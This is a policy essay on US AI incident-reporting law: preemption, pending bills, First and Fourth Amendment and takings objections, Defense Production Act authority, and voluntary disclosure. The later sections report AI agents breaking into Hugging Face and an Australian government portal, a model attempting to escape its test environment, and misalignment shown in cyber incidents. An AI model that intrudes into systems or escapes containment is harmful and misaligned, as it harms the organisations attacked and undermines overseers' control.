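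On November 19, 2026, sixteen days after the election, Trahan published a revised summary of her proposal, which would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one and preempt weaker ones. She had not released the text of a revised bill by the end of the month. Under such a "floor", a state could keep a 24-hour reporting deadline even if the federal deadline were 72 hours. However, a court might struggle to decide which law was more protective if a state gave developers longer to report but covered more kinds of incident.

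Supporters of a single rulebook include Obernolte, whose office described the bill as a way to prevent "a patchwork of state regulations" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035.

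That estimate has little bearing on reporting by frontier developers. About $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI, and it rests on CCIA's own assumptions. Hardly any of the 131 laws require frontier developers to report incidents. The companies covered by those that do spend billions on AI, and sending similar reports to three states would cost them very little.

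The better argument for one rulebook is that different definitions waste time during an emergency. A developer whose model weights have just been stolen shouldn't need lawyers to check several definitions to decide whether the theft counts as an incident. California's law already partly solves this by letting the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict, which developers can then follow to comply with the state law. Congress could require states to accept a common federal form while still letting them ask for more information.

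For federal visibility, passing a law matters more than whether it sets a floor or a ceiling, since state reports don't automatically reach the federal government. But a floor would help if a later administration neglected its own reporting system, because California and New York would still receive reports and could pass some of them on.

Opinion on preemption doesn't closely follow party lines. Republican governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas opposed it, according to IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, has proposed a bill to set a federal floor, as Reed Smith's *Federal AI activity and the growing tension over state preemption* explains.

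### The bills' prospects

None of the federal bills had become law by early December 2026. Moran's bill is in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with him as its only sponsor (LegiScan, *AI Incident Reporting Act*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act went to the same committee and to the Science Committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), and it had 11 cosponsors in mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring. The kill switch bill was in the Homeland Security Committee on November 26. The House has been slow to act even on bills that leave committee. Eleven AI bills left committee over the summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

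All of these bills will expire when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors would have to introduce them again. Democrats will then set the agenda in both chambers, but most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate and either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto. The National Law Review notes that his administration has opposed binding safety mandates. It says that bipartisan bills such as the FRONTIER Act are better suited to the 60-vote rule, and that others may have to be attached to must-pass legislation such as the annual defense bill. Public opinion might help, since 66 percent of registered voters in an October survey wanted more regulation of AI. A law that passed could still face a First Amendment challenge.

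Lieu wants the House to pass the kill switch bill before January. He has more influence than most sponsors, because House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on November 18. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), he is also drafting a broader bill on testing, audits and disclosure that would let states go further than the federal government.

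## The case against compelled disclosure

Some critics hope Congress passes none of these bills. They think the government should not demand a company's private research before anyone can point to a harm, and they expect officials to turn the reports into a licensing system or use them against companies they dislike. Several of their arguments have a basis in the Constitution, and xAI is making some of them in a court challenge to a California disclosure law.

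### Reports before any harm

A reporting law makes every developer above a threshold describe its research, even if no one suspects it of wrongdoing, whereas police normally need evidence of a crime before they can search a business. In *Executive Orders on AI*, a Mercatus Center brief, Mehra (2025) complains that the 2023 order treated AI as a "speculative future threat" and tried to reduce risks before they appeared. President George H. W. Bush raised a similar objection when he renewed the Defense Production Act in 1992, warning that using section 705 to collect industrial data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans" (quoted in Bullock).

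Cyber risks are hard to call "speculative" after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The word is fairer for dangers with no public example yet, such as an attack with a pathogen that a model designed. But American law often requires notice before any harm. A 1976 statute requires a company to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it starts making a new chemical, even if nobody thinks the chemical is poisonous.

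That statute's history also supports the critics' fear of licensing. For 40 years, a company could start production when the 90 days ran out unless the agency objected. In 2016, Congress made companies wait until the agency decides whether the chemical presents an unreasonable risk, which turned a duty to notify into something close to a licensing requirement. Not every reporting duty changes this way. Large investment managers have filed quarterly lists of their shareholdings since the late 1970s and still don't need government approval to trade.

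For AI, reports could quickly lead to restrictions, because the FRONTIER Act would both require the reports and let the government suspend models. But Commerce restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026 without any reporting law, so blocking such a law does little to protect developers from restrictions.

Critics also worry about which companies officials will target. Morgan (2026), in *Justices' "CVSG" Signals Interest in Drug Companies' Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*, calls disclosure "the feckless legislator's favorite tool" and warns that governments could use it against any industry that becomes unpopular enough. Morgan works for the Washington Legal Foundation, which litigates for free enterprise. People with different politics could share his concern after Judge Lin found that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. An administration that had every developer's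 incident reports could leak the embarrassing ones, or use a trivial one as grounds to investigate a developer that had criticized it.

The best reply comes from tax law. President Nixon's aides pressed the IRS to go after his enemies, and in 1976 Congress responded by strictly limiting who could see tax returns, while still letting the government collect them. Moran's bill similarly restricts the use of a report against the developer that filed it. Such rules deter misuse but don't eliminate it. An IRS contractor gave journalists the tax returns of Donald Trump and thousands of other wealthy people, and a judge sentenced him to five years in prison in 2024.

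### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain the three tests that courts apply when a law makes a company disclose something:

- **Strict scrutiny** requires the government to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Laws rarely survive it.
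- **Intermediate scrutiny**, from the *Central Hudson* case of 1980, applies to commercial speech such as advertising. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary.
- **The *Zauderer* test**, from 1985, applies to commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial". The law must be reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws pass.

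Philip Zauderer was an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost. He didn't mention that they might still owe court costs, and the Supreme Court let the state require him to say so.

In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court refused to apply this lenient test to a California law that required licensed pregnancy clinics, including ones that opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. The Court refused because the notice described the state's services instead of the clinics' own, and because abortion is a controversial topic. It also ruled against a separate notice for unlicensed clinics, partly because California had shown only a hypothetical harm. A developer could cite that part of the ruling against a law aimed at harms that haven't happened yet.

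The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, went further in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). California had ordered large social media companies to report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and misinformation. The court applied strict scrutiny because it decided that the law made the companies give opinions on politically charged questions. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), it applied strict scrutiny even to confidential reports, because the reports required online businesses to judge which content might harm children. A developer could therefore object to a requirement to report its opinions, even if the report were confidential.

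The most useful precedent for AI reporting concerns drug prices. Oregon requires manufacturers to explain to the state why they raised the price of certain drugs by 10 percent or more, and it generally publishes the explanations unless they contain trade secrets. In the Ninth Circuit's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), Judge Lucy Koh upheld this requirement. She distinguished reports to a government agency from messages a company must deliver to its customers or the public. Chemical makers' reports to the EPA and medical device makers' injury reports to the Food and Drug Administration are examples of reports to an agency.

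Readers may mistake a company's compelled public statement for its own view, and the statement may undercut what the company wants to tell them. An official who reads a confidential answer knows that the law required it, and the answer doesn't change the company's message to anyone else. The Supreme Court drew a related line in a 1988 case about charity fundraisers. A state couldn't make them tell potential donors how much of the money they kept, but it could require them to file the figures, which it could then publish itself. Two other federal appeals courts have since rejected the idea that factual reports to an agency are compelled speech, one of them in a case about the investment managers' quarterly lists.

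Koh thought courts should presume strict scrutiny only when a required report must include a political or ideological opinion. But she didn't have to decide that question, because Oregon's rule survived intermediate scrutiny as a regulation of commercial speech about drugs already on sale. Judge Carlos Bea dissented in part, arguing that an explanation of pricing strategy isn't commercial speech.

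Their disagreement matters for AI because a model that a developer uses only internally isn't on the market, so a report about it might not count as commercial speech. If courts presume strict scrutiny for every required report and make an exception only for commercial speech, reports on internal models might face strict scrutiny. Under Koh's approach, a requirement to report facts about such a model would probably be upheld.

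The questions also need careful wording. Asking whether and when thieves copied a model's weights calls for facts, while asking how likely the model is to cause a catastrophe calls for judgment, though about the company's own technology and not a political dispute. California's quarterly summaries of risk from internal use require such judgments, so they are easier to challenge than the state's incident reports.

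The drug companies have asked the Supreme Court to hear their case, *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day* (2026). xAI filed a brief in March, according to the docket. According to Morgan, xAI argues that if Oregon's law is constitutional, the government can demand any information it thinks consumers might find interesting. On June 22, the Court invited the federal government to give its views.

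### xAI's suit against California

xAI's own case is about a California law known as AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026. Developers that offer generative AI to Californians must post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites. The summary has to cover twelve topics, including who owns the datasets, how large they are, and whether they contain copyrighted works or personal information. xAI sued on December 29, 2025, and later called the law a "trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime" that would give competitors a roadmap (Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*).

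On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints his reasoning. He considered the summaries commercial speech because they help people choose between models. He was tempted to apply *Zauderer* but used the stricter *Central Hudson* test because the Supreme Court has rarely applied *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing" but had not shown that it was likely to win.

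xAI's trade-secret claim also failed at this stage. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* explains that Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but xAI hadn't identified its own with enough precision.

xAI appealed. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech group at Columbia University, supported California on the speech claim and argued that governments should have "substantial leeway" to require accurate commercial information (Knight Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*). At the hearing on November 18, the judges seemed skeptical of xAI and cited recent rulings that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported. The court had not published a decision by November 28,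 according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*.

A win for xAI would threaten laws that make developers publish information, such as the safety frameworks required by California's SB 53. It would be less of a threat to confidential incident reporting requirements, unless the judges also rejected Koh's distinction between disclosure to agencies and disclosure to the public.

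### Demands for records

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, and it protects companies' papers as well as people's homes. But in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court set an easy test for most government demands for records. The FTC had ordered salt producers to file reports showing that they were obeying an earlier order against price-fixing. The Court held that an agency must have authority for its inquiry, and that its demand must be reasonably specific and relevant. Judges still apply this test to FTC demands. An agency may investigate "just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law, which mostly defeats the legal argument that the government must show harm first.

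A company must have a chance to object to a demand for its records before the government punishes it for refusing. Los Angeles used to require hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer who asked, and an owner who refused could go to jail. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the rule 5–4 because owners couldn't first ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, supported the hotel owners.

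The Court relaxes these protections for "closely regulated" industries, but in *Patel* it counted only four: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. AI development has no comparable history of regulation. Inspectors would therefore normally need a warrant to enter a laboratory over the developer's objection, although they could obtain one under a neutral inspection plan without evidence of a violation.

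Standing reports are harder to classify. In 1974, the Supreme Court upheld a rule that makes banks report large cash transactions, but in 2019 a federal judge in New York blocked a city law that would have required Airbnb and similar companies to hand over data on their hosts every month. A rule that made developers send the government their users' conversations in bulk would have the same problem. A requirement to report the theft of a model's weights would be much easier to defend, because the report would contain no customer records.

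Congress can meet the requirement in *Patel* by letting developers challenge a demand in court before they have to pay a fine. It should also stop daily fines from accumulating while a judge considers a good-faith challenge. Otherwise, a developer facing fines of $1 million a day might comply even if it had a good case.

### Trade secrets

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property. Monsanto had given the EPA test data on its pesticides, and a new law let the agency disclose much of it. The outcome depended on what the government had promised when Monsanto submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978, the law had guaranteed secrecy for data companies marked as trade secrets, so disclosing data from those years could be a taking. After 1978, Monsanto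 knew the agency might disclose its data and submitted it anyway in exchange for permission to sell pesticides, so disclosing that data was not a taking. The Court said the proper remedy was payment, not an order to stop the disclosures.

A developer that files a report gets no such permission in return, because it doesn't need a license to train or sell a model. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court said that selling produce isn't a special benefit that the government can exchange for property. Developers could argue the same about selling access to a model, so a law that made them publish genuine trade secrets would be harder to defend than *Monsanto* suggests.

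A confidential report mostly avoids this problem, because a secret keeps its value if only officials know it. Oregon's record is reassuring. By December 2023, drug companies had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets in their reports to the state. The Ninth Circuit noted that the state had never published any of them, although the law allows it to do so when the public interest requires.

Federal law also protects information that companies submit. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request an agency's records, but it exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Agencies generally have to notify a company before releasing information the company has marked confidential, which gives it time to sue. A federal employee who discloses trade secrets without legal authority can go to prison for up to a year and must be fired.

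### Spies, paperwork and expertise

These penalties don't deter foreign spies. In 2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China got into the email account of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department sent developers its mandatory survey a few months later. In January 2024, hackers broke into a CISA system where chemical plants had filed lists of their hazardous chemicals and their security plans. CISA found no evidence that the hackers had taken the data, but critics fear that with a similar central store of developers' filings, one break-in could show a spy how several frontier developers guard their models.

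Foreign spies already target the developers, and most of the bills would leave the weights with the company. The government can also limit the damage from a leak by collecting less. A notice of stolen weights doesn't have to describe the model's design, and an inspector can read a security plan at the developer's office without taking a copy.

The cost objection is weak for frontier developers but strong for small ones. At $200 an hour, the 333 hours a year implied by BIS's estimate would cost each company about $67,000. The earlier run of 10^26 operations would cost $139 million at $2 per chip-hour, so the paperwork would add about 0.05 percent. But a run of 10^23 operations, the 2023 order's threshold for biological models, would cost only about $139,000, and the same paperwork would add almost 50 percent. AB 2013 has no compute threshold, so it covers small developers too, though summarizing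 training data should take much less time than answering BIS's questions.

Agencies may also collect reports that they can't interpret or don't use. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which opposed BIS's 2024 proposal, had earlier sued California over a requirement that charities file confidential lists of their major donors. The trial judge found no case in which having the lists in advance had helped an investigation. The foundation also discovered nearly 2,000 of the confidential filings on the state's public website. In 2021, the Supreme Court struck down the requirement because it burdened freedom of association and was much broader than the state needed.

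Banks face penalties for failing to report suspicious transactions, so they report far too many. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, the median bank heard back from law enforcement about only 4 percent of its reports. There are so few frontier developers that they would send far fewer reports, and a small team could read every one. The team would need technical training, so Congress should fund that training in the same law that creates the duty to report.

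### How strong the constitutional arguments are

The table ranks the arguments from strongest to weakest. Under the narrow requirement, a developer reports facts about incidents, security or training runs confidentially to an agency, and can ask a court to review the demand. Under the broad requirement, a developer must publish its training methods and its opinion of the risks.

| Rank | Against a narrow confidential report | Against a broad public report |
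| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Compelled speech: weak, but unsettled for models that aren't on the market | Compelled speech: strong, especially against required opinions |
| 2 | Unreasonable search: weak, because the developer can object before it has to pay | Trade secrets: moderate, and stronger if the law exposes valuable technical details |
| 3 | Trade secrets: very weak as long as the agency keeps the report secret | Unreasonable search: weak, because the developer writes the report itself and no one inspects its files |

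## Whether the Defense Production Act can carry standing reports

A narrow, confidential reporting rule would probably survive the constitutional objections, but an agency also needs a statute that lets it impose one. A president who didn't want to wait for Congress could use section 705 of the Defense Production Act, as President Biden did in 2023. Critics say Biden misused the Act, and no court has ruled on the question. Even if the critics are wrong, section 705 expires unless Congress keeps renewing it.

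### A law about production

Mehra argues that Congress wrote the Act to get goods made and delivered, that AI isn't in short supply, and that reports about training runs don't produce more of it. She suspects that officials mainly wanted the information to design future regulations. The U.S. Code gives her some support, because section 705 covers only information for "the enforcement or the administration" of the Act. The reports must therefore help the President do something the Act allows, such as give military orders priority, subsidize production or study an industry.

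An industry study fits the Act most easily, because the Act's broad definition of national defense covers the protection of critical infrastructure, including "cyber-based" systems. The government could naturally study whether American developers can supply secure and reliable models for defending a power grid. How a developer uses AI to speed up its own research is less closely connected to national defense.

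Mehra also objects that the 2023 order pursued vague aims such as ethical development and less bias. Those aims come from the order's opening sections, but Section 4.2, which required the reports, gave its purpose as the "continuous availability" of safe and reliable AI, including for national defense and critical infrastructure. Its drafters seem to have chosen words that suit the Defense Production Act.

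Reporting also doesn't restrict production, since a company that files a report can still train and release what it likes. And the Act has never covered only production. During the Korean War, the Office of Price Stabilization used section 705 to collect information for price controls. Bullock adds that presidents have used the Act to block Chinese companies from buying stakes in American semiconductor companies. But Congress authorized price controls and the blocking of takeovers in separate provisions, and it has written no such provision for AI safety. These precedents show that officials can use section 705 to help run a program Congress has created, but not that a president can use it to create a new one.

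### Use in peacetime

The text of the Defense Production Act doesn't support the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's 2024 claim to BIS that it is an "emergency" law. One provision, which Mehra quotes, directs the President to secure supplies for defense needs "during peacetime, graduated mobilization, and national emergency", and section 705 doesn't require him to declare an emergency before using it. A House bill to renew the Act would add an emergency requirement to the President's power to put government orders first, which would be unnecessary if the whole Act already had one.

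Presidents have used the Act for purposes well short of war. Reagan used it for research into mining rare earth minerals, and Biden used it to speed up production of baby formula. Trump invoked it in April 2026 to expand natural gas supplies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes money for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. In the Cato Institute essay *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026) complains that the Act has become a "general-purpose tool" of presidents from both parties.

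That history is weaker legal evidence than it looks. Most of these cases involved subsidies or priority orders, which rest on other parts of the Act, and Mehra thinks the baby formula order went beyond what the Act allows. But the Act's text is enough to refute the objection about emergencies.

### Surveys and standing duties

Past practice favors the critics more clearly on continuing reports, because BIS normally surveys an industry once and writes an assessment, rather than requiring quarterly reports with no end date. It was still using one-time surveys in November 2026, when it planned to ask about 500 manufacturers what was holding back additive manufacturing, or industrial 3D printing (Newsroom America).

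The text of the Defense Production Act is more flexible than the way it has been used. Section 705 lets the President issue regulations and require companies to keep records, and both powers suit a reporting duty that lasts for years. This supports Bullock's view that a survey can be continuous. However, BIS's 2024 proposal would have let the agency ask indefinitely about almost any safety or national security concern, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement to define an inquiry's scope and purpose first.

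A cautious president could send developers a new survey every six months instead, each with its own stated scope. BIS would get much of the same information and would have to justify its questions each time. But it might miss a training run that a company planned and finished between surveys.

### Clear authorization from Congress

Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear authorization from Congress for agency powers of vast economic or political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used the doctrine to reject the EPA's claim that an old provision of the Clean Air Act let it shift electricity generation away from coal. Mehra thinks courts could treat AI reporting the same way. She cites the cost of preparing disclosures, possible delays to products, and the 694 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2024.

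The costs are tiny by the standards of these cases. BIS estimates that all the new respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year, which comes to $1 million at $200 an hour. The student loan plan that the Court struck down in 2023 would have canceled about $430 billion of debt. The proposal's political significance is harder to dismiss, and a developer's lawyers would surely quote Bullock, who defends the proposal and called it the most significant federal AI regulation to date.

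Supporters can reply that section 705 is clear, as the former judge Jamie Baker has said. But Baker also predicted that using it on private AI companies would meet "challenge and controversy". Congress plainly let the President demand information from any company, but was less clear about whether overseeing AI safety is part of administering the Act.

Mehra expects judges to give a president more leeway if the order responds to foreign threats, because the Constitution gives the president independent powers in foreign affairs. That assumption has been less safe since February 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act doesn't authorize tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine.

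Still, the two sides are closer than they first appear. Mehra accepts that a president could probably make developers disclose security vulnerabilities, if the order addressed specific threats and had a concrete "nexus", or connection, to national defense. She takes the nexus test from *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a 1996 case in the D.C. Circuit about President Clinton's power over federal contractors. (The court struck down Clinton's order because it conflicted with labor law.)

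She wrote in January 2025, before Anthropic announced Mythos and before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The threats are easier to identify now. An order limited to the theft of model weights, the security protecting them, and models' ability to attack critical infrastructure would meet most of her conditions and would probably be lawful. A broader order that let BIS ask about any safety concern would be legally riskier.

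### Who could sue

A plaintiff in federal court has to show that the policy injures it, so the likely challengers are the developers that would have to report, or a trade association with one of them as a member. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation couldn't sue just because it thinks the policy is unlawful. Anthropic and OpenAI raised no basic objection in 2024, but one unwilling company could sue, and xAI is already fighting California's disclosure law.

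A developer could ask a court to block the rule before the first deadline. It could also ignore a subpoena, wait for the government to ask a judge to enforce it, and then argue that the Act doesn't authorize the demand. The first course is safer, because willfully refusing a lawful demand is a crime. Either way, the developer would be opposing the agency that also controls its exports, so some developers would probably answer the questions even if they thought they could win.

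### The expiry date

Most of the Act's powers end on a date set in section 717. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) does not list section 705 among the four permanent provisions. Congress has renewed parts of the Act at least 53 times since 1950, or about once every 17 months, but it has let the Act lapse at least twice in the past 40 years. The first lapse ran from October 1990 to August 1991, so most of the Act was not in force during the Gulf War.

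| Renewal | When it became law | New expiry date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defense authorization act for 2019 | August 2018 | September 30, 2025 |
| Funding law that ended the 2025 lapse | November 12, 2025 | January 30, 2026 |
| Defense authorization act for 2026 | December 2025 | September 30, 2026 |
| Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027 | Early September 2026 | December 11, 2026 |

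Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse* explains that contracts agencies had already made under the Act remained valid during the lapse of October and November 2025. But a duty to report would probably have stopped applying, because it is not a contract. If BIS's proposed rule had been in force, the October 15 notices would have come due during the lapse. The government could still have taken a company to court for ignoring a survey due in September, because the Act preserves lawsuits over earlier violations.

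Section 705 gives the President its powers while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter", so a president could argue that BIS may keep asking questions during a lapse. But section 717 ends section 705 itself, and the powers probably end with it. A developer that wanted to delay its answers could credibly cite section 717.

The September 2026 extension covers section 705. Section 2004 of *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), the Senate Appropriations Committee's August 2 text, moves the date in section 717(a) from September 30 to December 11. The Senate passed the measure 90–6 and the House cleared it 370–48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The Trucker, a trade publication, lists defense production among the programs the signed law extended.

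As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed a later renewal. On November 30, CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reported that lawmakers had not agreed on what would follow the current funding law. The White House had suggested another short-term measure, which could run through March 31. If Congress extends the Act only to that date, a president who began writing a reporting rule in December could lose the authority for it before finishing it.

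### What H.R. 7688 would change

The *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (H.R. 7688), a House bill, would renew the Defense Production Act until September 30, 2031. Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, introduced it in February with members of both parties, and the Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0. It had no Senate companion as of August 13, according to the Congressional Research Service. Like the AI bills, it will expire on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes it first.

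The bill would raise the maximum fine for refusing to provide information from $10,000 to $100,000. Reuters reported in July 2026 that Anthropic had $65 billion in annualized revenue. At that rate, the company would take in the current maximum in about five seconds and the proposed one in about 49 seconds. The increase may also matter less than it seems, because general federal sentencing law appears to allow fines of up to $200,000 for a corporation that commits an offense of this grade.

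Another clause would prohibit the use of section 705 to obtain sensitive personal information, meaning details whose loss or disclosure could seriously harm or embarrass someone. BIS could still ask how many employees have access to a model's weights, but it probably couldn't ask for their background checks. A developer would also have grounds to remove users' private details from any logs it handed over. This would ease some privacy concerns about compelled reports while only slightly reducing what the government could learn about the models.

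The bill would also create a subcommittee on emerging technology within the committee that coordinates use of the Act. The subcommittee would study how technologies, potentially including AI, could help national defense and fill gaps in supply chains. The bill gives it no new power to make developers report, so it would depend largely on information other officials had already collected.

A less noticeable edit could affect AI reporting more than any of these. Section 705 now lets the President obtain information that is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", to administer the Act. H.R. 7688 would shorten that phrase to "necessary" and limit industry studies to "essential" information. Courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes in 2024, but the Supreme Court has named "appropriate" as a word that leaves an agency some flexibility. Without that word, a developer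 could argue that BIS didn't need the answer to a question, even if the question was useful.

However, the bill would expand the definition of national defense to include public health emergency preparedness, making it easier to justify questions about models that could help design a pathogen. It would also require civil suits challenging actions under the Act to be filed directly in the D.C. Circuit, so a developer could no longer choose a court more likely to rule in its favor. For AI reporting, the bill would give the government a longer-lasting power that is narrower in some respects.

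### A ruling or a sentence

A court could settle whether section 705 covers AI reporting, but only after a president issued a new order and a developer challenged it. The case could outlast the Act's latest extension, and the ruling might depend on the details of that one order. The renewals since 2025 are also little evidence that Congress thinks section 705 covers AI reporting. None of them forbade AI surveys, but Trump had already revoked Biden's order, so lawmakers had no order to reject.

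Congress could settle the matter with a one-sentence amendment to section 705, much as it did in 2003 when it added industry studies. The amendment could allow the President to require regular reports from frontier developers on their training runs, models' capabilities, security and incidents. That would answer all four objections, though Congress would also have to exempt section 705 from the expiry date to prevent another lapse from interrupting the reports. Congress could just as easily exclude AI safety from section 705. H.R. 7688 neither authorizes regular reports nor excludes AI safety.

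## Whether companies disclose what matters without compulsion

As of early December 2026, the federal government still learned about most incidents and unreleased models because a company chose to tell it. Supporters of voluntary cooperation expect companies to share what matters. Two studies from 2025 scored what companies publish, and the incidents of 2026 show how quickly two developers admitted their failures. The incidents are imperfect evidence of what companies do without compulsion, because California's reporting law was already in force, and by autumn the FTC was investigating the industry and several reporting bills were pending in Congress. A developer that disclosed a failure may have been trying to act before the law forced it to.

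### Scores for public disclosure

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on the eight commitments they made to the Biden White House in 2023 and 2024. The commitments were vague, so the researchers turned them into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a program to detect insider threats. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that the answer was yes. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 75.6 percent of the 480 answers. The whole team settled the rest.

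The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80 and Google at 77. Apple scored lowest, at 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies. The overall average therefore understates the performance of the companies that matter most to the government.

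One question was whether the company shared nonpublic information with the government. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned that point, through their 2024 memoranda with CAISI's predecessor. Google DeepMind and Microsoft have since signed agreements with CAISI, so companies might now earn four of the 16 possible points on that question.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 percent in their summary but 22.9 percent in their results. The lower figure is probably right, because eleven companies scored zero on the three questions and none scored full marks. The other five could therefore have earned at most ten of the 48 available points, or 20.8 percent.

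A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public proof that a company kept its promise, not that the company broke it. A developer might have excellent defenses against dishonest employees and sensibly refuse to describe them. The low scores are better evidence that outsiders can't check the companies' security than that the security is bad.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 on how much they publish about building, testing and distributing their main models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95 and xAI 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta were in a middle group of seven that averaged 36. The researchers suggest that the biggest developers want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little incentive to earn a high one.

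The drop since 2024 is hard to interpret because the researchers changed many of the questions and scored some companies, including xAI, for the first time. The new companies don't explain all of it, since OpenAI's score fell 14 points and Meta's fell 29, but the new questions might. Cases where a company stopped publishing something it had published before are better evidence that disclosure has declined. AI21 Labs, a smaller developer, disclosed how much computation it had used to train its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

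The index scores also partly reflect how much effort companies put into reporting. Six companies, including Anthropic and xAI, didn't submit a report, so the researchers searched for the information themselves. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. The two studies share two authors and use similar methods, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be.

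### System cards and risk reports

Developers usually publish a system card when they release a model, and some cards are frank. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model tried to escape its closed test environment in 1.5 percent of certain runs. Anthropic had set tasks that the model couldn't complete without escaping, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary use. But Anthropic could have left it out if it had wanted to hide bad news.

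Wan and colleagues found that companies publish many test results but often describe their methods in too little detail for others to repeat the tests. No company in their sample adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data. An official reading a system card may therefore be unable to tell whether a model solved a problem or had already seen the answer.

Even an honest card can omit a model's worst behavior, because the company may not know about it. In September 2026, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment as severe as its models showed in several cyber incidents. It has since added tests for that behavior but expects that other gaps remain.

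The best example of voluntary disclosure dates from October 2025, after California had enacted its reporting law but before the law took effect. Anthropic published a report in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that the company's deployed models would act on their own in ways that substantially contributed to a later catastrophe. They judged the risk very low but not negligible. Anthropic also published two reviews of the report, one by its own staff and one by METR. The government could therefore read an outside expert's opinion of the company's reasoning, which a system card normally doesn't include.

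### When the companies and the public found out

Incidents are a harder test than system cards, because a company that admits one can expect bad headlines and questions from regulators.

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to disclose the attack by OpenAI's agents. The attack took place between July 11 and 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. It told the public the next day.

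OpenAI's agents also got into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics and opened nonpublic files. The Tom's Hardware article *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents* reports that OpenAI took 84 days to notify the agency. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach on about September 24, so the 84 days must have started by about July 2.

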